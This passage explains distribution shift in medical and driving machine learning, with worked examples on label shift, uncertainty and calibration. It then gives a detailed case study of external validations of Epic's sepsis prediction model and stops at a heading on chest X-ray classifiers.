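# Distribution shift in medicine and autonomous driving: why training data and deployment data differ, and what safety requirements change

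## What distribution shift is and why high stakes change the problem

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Most such models in medicine and driving are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples that pair an input $x$ with a correct answer $y$, such as a chest X-ray with a radiologist's diagnosis, or a few seconds of camera footage with the path a pedestrian then took. They fit the model to one part of these examples, the training data, and score it on another part, the test data. If the score is good enough, they deploy the model, often in hospitals or on streets that supplied none of the examples.

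Trusting a test score means assuming that training, test and deployment examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so that each is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution. The test then estimates the error rate from a random sample, as an opinion poll does. If a classifier errs on 50 of 1,000 test patients, the standard error of that 5% is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 1000}$, or about 0.7 percentage points, so the error rate over all future patients from the same distribution very probably lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. We can calculate this without knowing how the model works, but the result gives no information about patients from a different distribution, however large the test.

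As Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shifts 2.0*, the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) seldom holds outside the laboratory. Performance generally falls as the shift grows. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a count in which 81% of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology lost accuracy on external data. Some of those drops were too small to matter, but nearly a quarter of the algorithms lost 0.1 or more in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

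A shift can also be detectable but have little effect. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road tests from different weeks by training a classifier to tell which week a driving scenario came from. The classifier was right 53.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a change in the mix of scenarios does not necessarily affect every performance measure equally. For example, an increase in U-turns may not affect a measure of near-misses with lorries at all.

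### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual classification of distribution shifts starts from the two ways to factor the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$: $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. $P(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $P(y)$ how often each answer is correct. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer given the input, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs for a given answer.

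- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In medicine, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, give differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes. The driving example of Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night.
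- Label shift: $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. During an outbreak of flu more of the people who cough have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before, an example from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). On the road, pedestrians at the kerb may step out far more often near a school than in the training data, while those who step out look and move much as they do elsewhere.
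- Concept shift: $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. A revision of diagnostic criteria gives the same patient a different correct diagnosis. In driving, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, note that pedestrian habits and priority differ between countries, so that the same person waiting at the same kind of crossing may walk in one country and wait in another.

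Label shift can make a model's alarms much less reliable even when neither the disease nor the model changes. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. At a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 160 ill people and 40 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80%. At a hospital where only 40 in 1,000 are ill, the same model flags 32 ill people and 48 healthy ones, and its positive predictive value falls to 40%. $P(y \mid x)$, the chance that a patient with given findings is ill, therefore also changes under label shift, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains. The defining feature of label shift is that $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same.

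That stability makes label shift the easiest of the three to repair. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a method that needs no diagnoses from the new hospital. The model flags 8% of patients there. If $p$ is the unknown share of ill patients, then $0.80p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.08$, so $p = 4\%$, and staff can rescale the model's probabilities to match. For covariate shift, the chapter recommends weighting each training example by how much more common its kind is in the new setting. This fails when the new setting contains inputs that never occurred in training, because the ratio is then infinite. Concept shift usually requires new labels.

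Researchers disagree about whether it is necessary to know which kind of shift has occurred. Ullrich and colleagues think that in practice recognising a shift matters more than identifying its kind, since the process that generates driving data is mostly unobservable. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, take the opposite view for hospitals, because the wrong correction can do harm. In the example above, suppose 20% of patients are still ill, but with a new scanner the model flags only 35% of ill patients and 1.25% of healthy ones. The model again flags 8% of all patients, so the equation again returns 4% instead of 20%, and the correction lowers the risk estimates of patients who are as ill as before.

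Roschewitz and colleagues also compared a test on the model's outputs with tests on image features, and found that the better test depends on the kind of shift. The output test was better at detecting changes in disease frequency. But with 250 mammography exams, it detected only 25% of scanner changes, while the image-based tests detected at least 80%, except for one that used an untrained network. (Their formal definition of label shift holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed, but their method relies on the usual condition.) The two positions are partly compatible, because a car can slow down once a shift is detected, even if the engineer who must repair the model still needs to find the cause.

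*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the different kinds of shift occur together more often than not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK. They class this as covariate shift because vehicles, weather and road layout differ, but it also involves concept shift, because the car must now drive in the other lane when it sees the same empty two-lane road.

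### Where mismatches come from

Equipment is the most tangible source of shift. Cameras blur, sensor mountings loosen and vibrate, and hospitals buy scanners from different makers. Software can also alter a model's inputs without any visible change to the equipment. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system supplies Fahrenheit. An update to a records system or a car's software can have the same effect.

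Populations differ too, sometimes because of how developers recruited them. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease. Features like these, which predict the answer in the training data but have no lasting connection with it, are called shortcuts. According to the paper, no standard correction was likely to make the data usable.

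Recording and labelling practices also create differences in the data that are unrelated to the patients. Coding conventions in health records vary between institutions, as *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* notes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses a separate category, "annotation shift", for changes in labelling policy or in annotators' experience, and warns that correcting it may require relabelling some of the data.

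In driving, differences in place and weather combine to produce many distinct conditions. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) describes conditions by scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day and the other road users present. Even without counting road users, this coarse scheme has $2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 48$ combinations. Some, like snow in summer, hardly occur, and others are expensive or dangerous to record.

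Data changes over time even when a system stays where it is. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* separates slow changes, such as rising life expectancy, from sudden ones, such as the fall in deaths after a vaccination campaign. A deployed system can also alter its own data. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warns that a new predictive algorithm may change clinical practice, which changes the distribution of later records. If an alert leads doctors to treat earlier, some patients with alarming signs who would otherwise have deteriorated will recover. A model that retrains on their records may then learn that the signs are harmless.

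### Why no model is robust to every shift

Robust generalisation means maintaining performance on shifted data, which comes from sources or conditions that the training data did not cover. Malinin and colleagues state in *Shifts 2.0* that robustness to all shifts is impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. In its classical form, the theorem is that no learning method beats any other on cases outside its training data when performance is averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases.

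A simpler argument uses two possible worlds. Suppose a type of scanner that is absent from the training data produces a certain bright spot. In world A the spot marks a lesion, and in world B it is an artefact of the machine. The training images and labels are the same in both worlds, so a learning method produces the same model in both, and its output for the bright spot is wrong in one of them. If such images make up a share $\delta$ of cases in use, the model's error rates in the two worlds add up to at least $\delta$, so the error rate in the worse world is at least $\delta/2$. Adding more training images from the old scanners does not lower this bound.

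Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that this problem is hard to avoid even with only three candidate rules. When three different rules each assign yes or no to infinitely many possible inputs, at least two of them must agree on each input, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can then fill a training set of any size with inputs on which that pair agrees, and no learner can tell which of the two rules is true. The proof requires the learner to recover the true rule on every input, which is more than a hospital or a car company needs. But Yang and colleagues add that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A guarantee still requires some assumption that connects the region seen in training with the unseen one.

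Covariate shift assumes that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same when the inputs change, but this assumption alone does not guarantee that a model can be adapted successfully. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects theorems showing that an adaptation method can have an error above one half even when covariate shift holds and the old and new inputs are close by a standard measure of distance. The relation between input and answer may be stable, but the training data may not reveal it for all inputs.

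A model may still work in the next hospital despite these results. The proof lets an adversary choose any split between seen and unseen data, but real splits don't arise that way. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that the no-free-lunch theorem no longer holds once the set of possible worlds is restricted. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives its own impossibility example, in which all cats become dogs overnight, but observes that such extreme shifts are rare and that tasks usually change slowly. *Rural Readiness* (2026) bases a theory for hospitals on a modest assumption of this sort, that some single classifier works acceptably at all the hospitals in the data, even if each hospital could do better with its own.

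Such an assumption has to be tested empirically, and more data of the old kind cannot test it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that when two accounts agree on all the observations, only new kinds of evidence or a justified restriction can decide between them. For the bright spot, a few images from the new scanner with confirmed diagnoses would be enough. This is the reason for external validation, which tests a model at sites that were not involved in its development.

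### Two kinds of uncertainty

External validation cannot cover every future condition either, so some failures will remain, and a system needs a way to identify them. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives robustness and uncertainty estimation equal importance. An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to a prediction that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. It allows a system to defer a case to a human or a fallback, though the rule for when to defer is a separate problem. Labeling inputs "familiar" or "unfamiliar" is no substitute, because a model may handle some shifted data well and fail on rare cases within its own domain. *Shifts* scores robustness and uncertainty jointly, using error-retention curves, a tool from earlier research.

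Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and further learning cannot remove it. A cyclist approaching a junction may turn or go straight, and nothing yet visible shows which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and the right additional data would reduce it. Hodge and colleagues illustrate such gaps with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive). A rare European sign lies inside that domain but appears in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that appears in plenty of images, because of how the developers tuned the training.

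An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose predictions the system averages, and it can estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues (2021) add two terms. The average of the variances that the members predict represents noise, and the variance between their mean predictions represents lack of knowledge. Suppose three models predict how many metres a cyclist will cover in the next three seconds. On a familiar street, all three predict 10 with a variance of 4, so the total is 4, all of it noise. On ice, which the training data lacked, they predict 4, 10 and 16, each with a variance of 1. The noise term is 1 and the disagreement term is 24, for a total of 25. Any one of these models alone would have looked more confident on the ice than on the familiar street, because its predicted variance fell from 4 to 1.

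Ensembles also improve accuracy, because their members tend to learn different accidental patterns that partly cancel out. The gain is small compared with the error a shift adds. In a weather-forecasting task from the same paper, the typical temperature error of single models rose from 1.60 °C on in-domain data (test data from the same sources and conditions as the training data) to 2.60 °C in unfamiliar climates and seasons. An ensemble reduced the error in those unfamiliar conditions only to 2.37 °C. The two-worlds argument applies to uncertainty too. If every member was trained on data from the same old scanners, all may treat the bright spot the same way, and their agreement is then no evidence that they are right. Mukundan and colleagues also caution that uncertainty estimates can fail under shift.

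### Calibration

Many models express uncertainty as a probability. Calibration is the agreement between such stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all patients to whom a model assigns a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to be ill. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions into groups by stated probability, takes in each group $b$ the gap between the average stated probability $s_b$ and the observed frequency $o_b$, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to group size $n_b$:

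$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b - s_b \rvert$$

The model discussed earlier flags 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. At the first hospital, it flags 200 of 1,000 patients, of whom 160 are ill; among the other 800, 40 are ill. If the model assigns a risk of 80% to flagged patients and 5% to the rest, it is calibrated and its ECE is zero. At the second hospital, it flags 80 patients, of whom 32 are ill, and leaves 920, of whom 8 are ill. The observed frequencies are 40% and 0.9% instead of the predicted 80% and 5%, so the ECE is $0.08 \times 0.40 + 0.92 \times 0.041$, or about 0.07. The AUROC is the same at both hospitals because the model separates ill from healthy people equally well, so a validation study that reported only AUROC would miss the calibration error.

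Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a large error in one group of patients. In this example it is 7 percentage points, but the gap is 40 points for the flagged patients, on whom doctors will act. A low ECE also does not guarantee that a model is useful. A model that assigned every patient at the first hospital a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated but could not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

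### What a safety requirement changes

Ordinary accuracy counts every error equally, but in medicine and driving some errors do more harm than others, and that difference affects which decision is best. If missing an ill patient does 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary further test, the test is worthwhile whenever the risk of illness exceeds $1/(1+49)$, or 2%. At the first hospital, the unflagged patients have a risk of 5%, so doctors should test them all. At the second, their real risk is 0.9%, but the model's estimate is still 5%. Doctors who relied on that estimate would order 912 unnecessary tests to find 8 ill people, which would do more harm than good by the hospital's own weighting of the two errors.

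Rare conditions need separate evidence because they barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose a hazardous situation appears in ten of 10,000 test scenes. If the system fails in all ten, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Passing all ten is still weak evidence of safety, because a system that fails a quarter of the time would do so about once in eighteen tries. Collecting more such scenes is often the main obstacle. Hodge and colleagues note that some classes of data are too dangerous, expensive or infrequent to gather, and they review methods for generating artificial examples instead. These examples need to be checked against reality. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a roadside detector that was trained on images from a game engine and worked well on new images from the same engine, but failed badly in a real car because the engine had drawn every roadside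 with the same texture.

An average can hide high error rates for some groups of people, as well as in some situations. A model with an error rate of 2% for 95% of patients and 30% for the remaining 5% has an overall error rate of 3.4%. Similarly, Mukundan and colleagues argue against merging evidence into a single risk score because strength on one dimension can conceal a serious weakness on another. They also want assessors to ask whether anyone can detect an error and reverse its consequences.

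Hospitals and cars have very different amounts of time to detect a shift. A hospital may learn the true diagnosis weeks later, or never, if nobody investigates the patients whom the model cleared. The shift tests of Roschewitz and colleagues avoid the wait for diagnoses, but they compare batches of 100 to 1,000 images, so they don't protect the first patients on a faulty scanner. A car has seconds and must judge each scene as it comes. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection and planning what follows an alarm, such as human intervention or a safe fallback. At ten checks per second, a false alarm rate of 1% would interrupt the drive about every ten seconds.

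## Sepsis alerts that perform differently in each hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but in its first hours sepsis can look like many other illnesses. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, sells the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks those records for early signs. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, doctors and nurses see an alert.

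Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. During training, a penalty on large weights makes the model less likely to fit noise. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every hospital received the same weights.

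Version 2 followed in 2022 and uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can tune it on its own past records before switching it on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's count for August 2025, when 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

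### The 2021 validation at Michigan

To validate such a model externally, researchers leave it unchanged, define the outcome independently of the vendor, and compare the model's scores with the outcomes of consecutive patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, covered 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. It found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

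Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total), of which only 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors had already recognised many of those 843 cases, and the model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Changing the alert threshold would have reduced either missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.63 because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

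### Why version 1 fell short

Part of the gap came from the labels. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing habits vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. The two groups had measured different things. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but objected that its definition of sepsis mattered less to patients.

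The inputs had a related problem, which researchers call label leakage. Version 1 used about 50 variables, and Epic's director of nursing listed medication orders among them in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, so an antibiotic order is a shortcut that predicts sepsis very well in past records. It doesn't help a doctor who hasn't thought of sepsis, because there is no order yet.

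Kamran and colleagues measured how the AUROC changed with the scores they counted, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. It was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met those criteria. When the researchers also removed all scores after the first such order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. With those scores removed, the model flagged one in five sepsis cases, and 95% of its alarms were false.

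Leakage explains only part of that last drop. Early in a stay the record contains less information of every kind, so any model should do worse. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Version 1. This suggests that scarce early data accounted for more than half of Version 1's loss, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour for much of the rest.

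Patients and working practices also differ between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, which the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises, found that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very sick patients have abnormal readings for many reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out. The same thing can happen between departments. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 38% did in its intensive care unit. (Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages are a rough guide.)

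*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Over a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. Most patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, and Ostermayer and colleagues think this difference from Epic's original population probably contributed to the poor results. But they did not report accuracy by group, and they defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the effect of the population can't be separated from the effect of the definition using their data.

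### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores that the model produced in routine care. Each system had first tuned the model on its own records. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model did not flag.

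| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
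| Positive predictive value per encounter | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, next four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Median number of predictions per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. On the same encounters, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 0.07 and 0.14. But a threshold that works in one hospital may be wrong for another. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would get more false alarms than it needs to catch 60% of its cases.

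The AUROCs also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour and had no blood count result yet, because Version 2 cannot give reliable scores in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity at Michigan applies only to the remaining 70%, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

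Leakage seems to be a smaller problem than in version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. (Lactate is a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.) *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. Removing scores from after orders for cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference, but removing those from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under one definition of sepsis. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

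### How much of the difference is label shift?

The positive predictive value follows from sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $p$, the share of encounters with sepsis:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

For Michigan this gives $0.60 \times 0.041 = 0.025$ in the numerator, and false alarms add $0.17 \times 0.959 = 0.163$ to the denominator. The result is about 13%, as in the table. Under pure label shift, the model would have the same sensitivity and false alarm rate at MetroHealth, and only the prevalence would differ, at 1.8%. True alarms would fall to 0.011 per encounter while false alarms would stay almost the same at 0.167, so the positive predictive value would be about 6%.

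The real figure at MetroHealth was 20%, more than three times as high, because the model raised false alarms for only 4% of patients without sepsis instead of 17%. Something other than prevalence must have changed. Wong and colleagues point out that the model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department and did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose study hospitals were specialist centres with complex patients.

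Length of stay probably matters too. Half of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis left within about five hours, and the median patient there received 11 scores, compared with 93 at Michigan. Since a single high score counts a patient as flagged, a shorter stay leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. Part of MetroHealth's better specificity may therefore come from shorter stays rather than from scores that better distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

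### Counting patients, counting predictions and defining sepsis

Doctors and nurses have to respond to an alert when it appears, so they usually want to know whether sepsis is likely in the next few hours. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold correctly predicted sepsis within four hours, so staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 of them to find one case. Over the whole hospital stay the number was 4 to 8, which may be acceptable for putting patients on a watchlist but doesn't help staff much in deciding when to act.

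*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared per-patient and per-prediction results for version 2 of a sepsis model, used without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine near Boston. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

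Tuttle and colleagues argue that measuring performance per patient makes the model look better than it is, because it uses knowledge of the future. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the entire stay. This excludes false alarms from days before a patient developed sepsis. Their per-prediction method is stricter than most because they calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. A model therefore can't score higher just by predicting more sepsis in the first hours, when sepsis is more common. This may partly explain why their 0.62 is so far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found per prediction over four hours. The lack of tuning may also contribute.

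Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate. At Tufts, muting lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. If a patient triggers a false alarm at noon and begins to develop sepsis at six, an eight-hour mute hides any correct alert until eight.

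The definition of sepsis changes the results too. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters and scored it against three definitions in common use:

- Sepsis-3, a clinical research definition on which the hospitals had trained the model, requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The AUROC was 0.89.
- SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospital quality, relies on signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction. The AUROC was 0.94.
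- The Adult Sepsis Event, a public health definition, requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction. The AUROC was 0.85.

AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3. At thresholds that balanced missed cases and false alarms, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under the Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 cases were less than half as common as Sepsis-3 cases, which lowers the positive predictive value, as in the Michigan example. Changing the definition of sepsis is a form of concept shift, so the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021 is not directly comparable with the 0.82 to 0.92 from 2026. The fair comparison is Wong and colleagues' test of both versions of the model on the same patients.

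Calibration was weaker than ranking. At Mass General Brigham, the expected calibration error was 0.05 under the Sepsis-3 definition. This average error in the stated risk was larger than the average risk itself, because only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis.

### Different patients or a faulty model?

A model can score poorly at a new hospital because the model is bad or because the patients are different. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating these causes by reweighting the new hospital's patients so that the mix resembles the development data, then testing the model again. If the gap between internal and external results closes, the difference in patients explains it. If the gap remains, the model may have fitted noise, or the relation between inputs and outcome may have changed.

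They tested this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals, using models that predicted death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. They trained each model on data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth. At four of the five hospitals, performance was worse than in internal testing. After matching, the gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained more pronounced at Hospital 5, a difference that ordinary validation would not have shown.

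The best response depends on where the model will be used. The model that failed at Hospital 4 was still suitable for the four hospitals that had supplied its data, provided that a filter withheld predictions for very unusual patients. At Hospital 4, a substantial share of patients were unusual, so a filter would leave many without a prediction, and adapting the model would be better. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured how unusual each patient was with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is larger for patients unlike those in the autoencoder's training data.

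In all five hospitals the prediction error was markedly higher for unfamiliar patients, but some of the extra error could reflect their higher risk of death. The error measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). This score tends to rise with the death rate. A model that correctly gave everyone in a group a 3% risk would score 0.029, and one that correctly gave everyone in a sicker group an 8% risk would score 0.074.

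Wong and colleagues did not match patients between their four sites, so their explanations for the differences remain plausible but untested. One could reweight MetroHealth's encounters to resemble Michigan's in age, illness and length of stay, and see whether specificity falls from 0.96 towards 0.83. If it did, most of the difference would come from the patients. But reweighting can only use what the record contains, so it might miss a difference in how readily doctors order cultures.

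### Does local tuning solve the problem?

Tuning on a hospital's own records addresses several causes at once, because the model can learn the local frequency of sepsis, local laboratory habits and what a given order means there. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023. A year later, the model had an AUROC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had found at its three development sites. Dutta and colleagues think local training may explain why performance didn't drop as it usually does at a new site. They also saw no decline during the study, which lasted just under six months.

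The evidence that tuning brings a large benefit is weak, though. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the model, so the study had no untuned version for comparison. The untuned model at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, well within the range of the tuned ones. At about 60% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 14.5%, compared with 20% at Mass General Brigham, but the two studies selected scores differently and had different patients. A hospital could measure the benefit by running both versions on the same patients without showing clinicians the alerts.

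When a condition is rare, even a well-tuned model can produce more false alerts than correct ones. With MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8%, a model with 60% sensitivity would need 98.9% specificity for half of its alerts to be correct, which means cutting the false alarm rate from 4% to 1.1%. Small hospitals also have few cases for training a model. The two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham recorded 102 cases between them during the study, but they could rely on a model trained on the whole system's data.

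Once a model has been tuned on a hospital's records, a test at that hospital is no longer strictly external, even if it uses later patients. Because tuning gives each hospital a different model, good results at Emory are weaker evidence about performance in Michigan than they would be if both hospitals used the same model. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to validate the model locally.

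### When alerts change the data

Alerts are meant to change what doctors do, and some evidence suggests that they succeed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in 2019, in which doctors who saw the alerts gave antibiotics sooner. But cultures and antibiotics are also part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert can affect the label researchers later use to judge it.

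The bias can lower or raise the measured positive predictive value. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Prompt antibiotics prevent organ damage in five of the 20, so those five never meet the sepsis criteria and count as false alarms. That leaves 15 apparent successes. The alerts also lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for many of the other 80 patients. If ten of those have organ dysfunction from another cause, the cultures and antibiotics make them meet the definition of sepsis, and the measured positive predictive value is 25% instead of 20%. A model retrained on these records would be trained to treat the five as negative cases and the ten as positive cases, although its own alerts helped produce both labels.

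Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. As reassurance, they note that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. Neither point is conclusive, because the rate could have stayed stable if prevented cases and extra diagnoses cancelled out, and alerts from version 1 could have affected the earlier rates too. The comparison between versions may also favour version 2, because clinicians saw only its alerts during the study while version 1 ran in the background. Any orders prompted by those alerts would have tended to confirm version 2's predictions.

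Estimates of benefit to patients have a similar weakness. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on the model began. If the alerts also led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if nobody lived longer.

Running a model silently before launch, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, keeps its alerts from influencing the labels. This is harder once staff rely on the system, and Wong and colleagues could not do it because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A partial solution is to hide the alerts for some patients but record when they would have appeared, as the randomised study did for 313 patients, so that the model does not influence their treatment. A hospital could keep a small group like this for later testing and retraining,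 but it would have to justify withholding warnings that might help some of those patients.

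## Chest X-ray classifiers that learn the hospital instead of the disease

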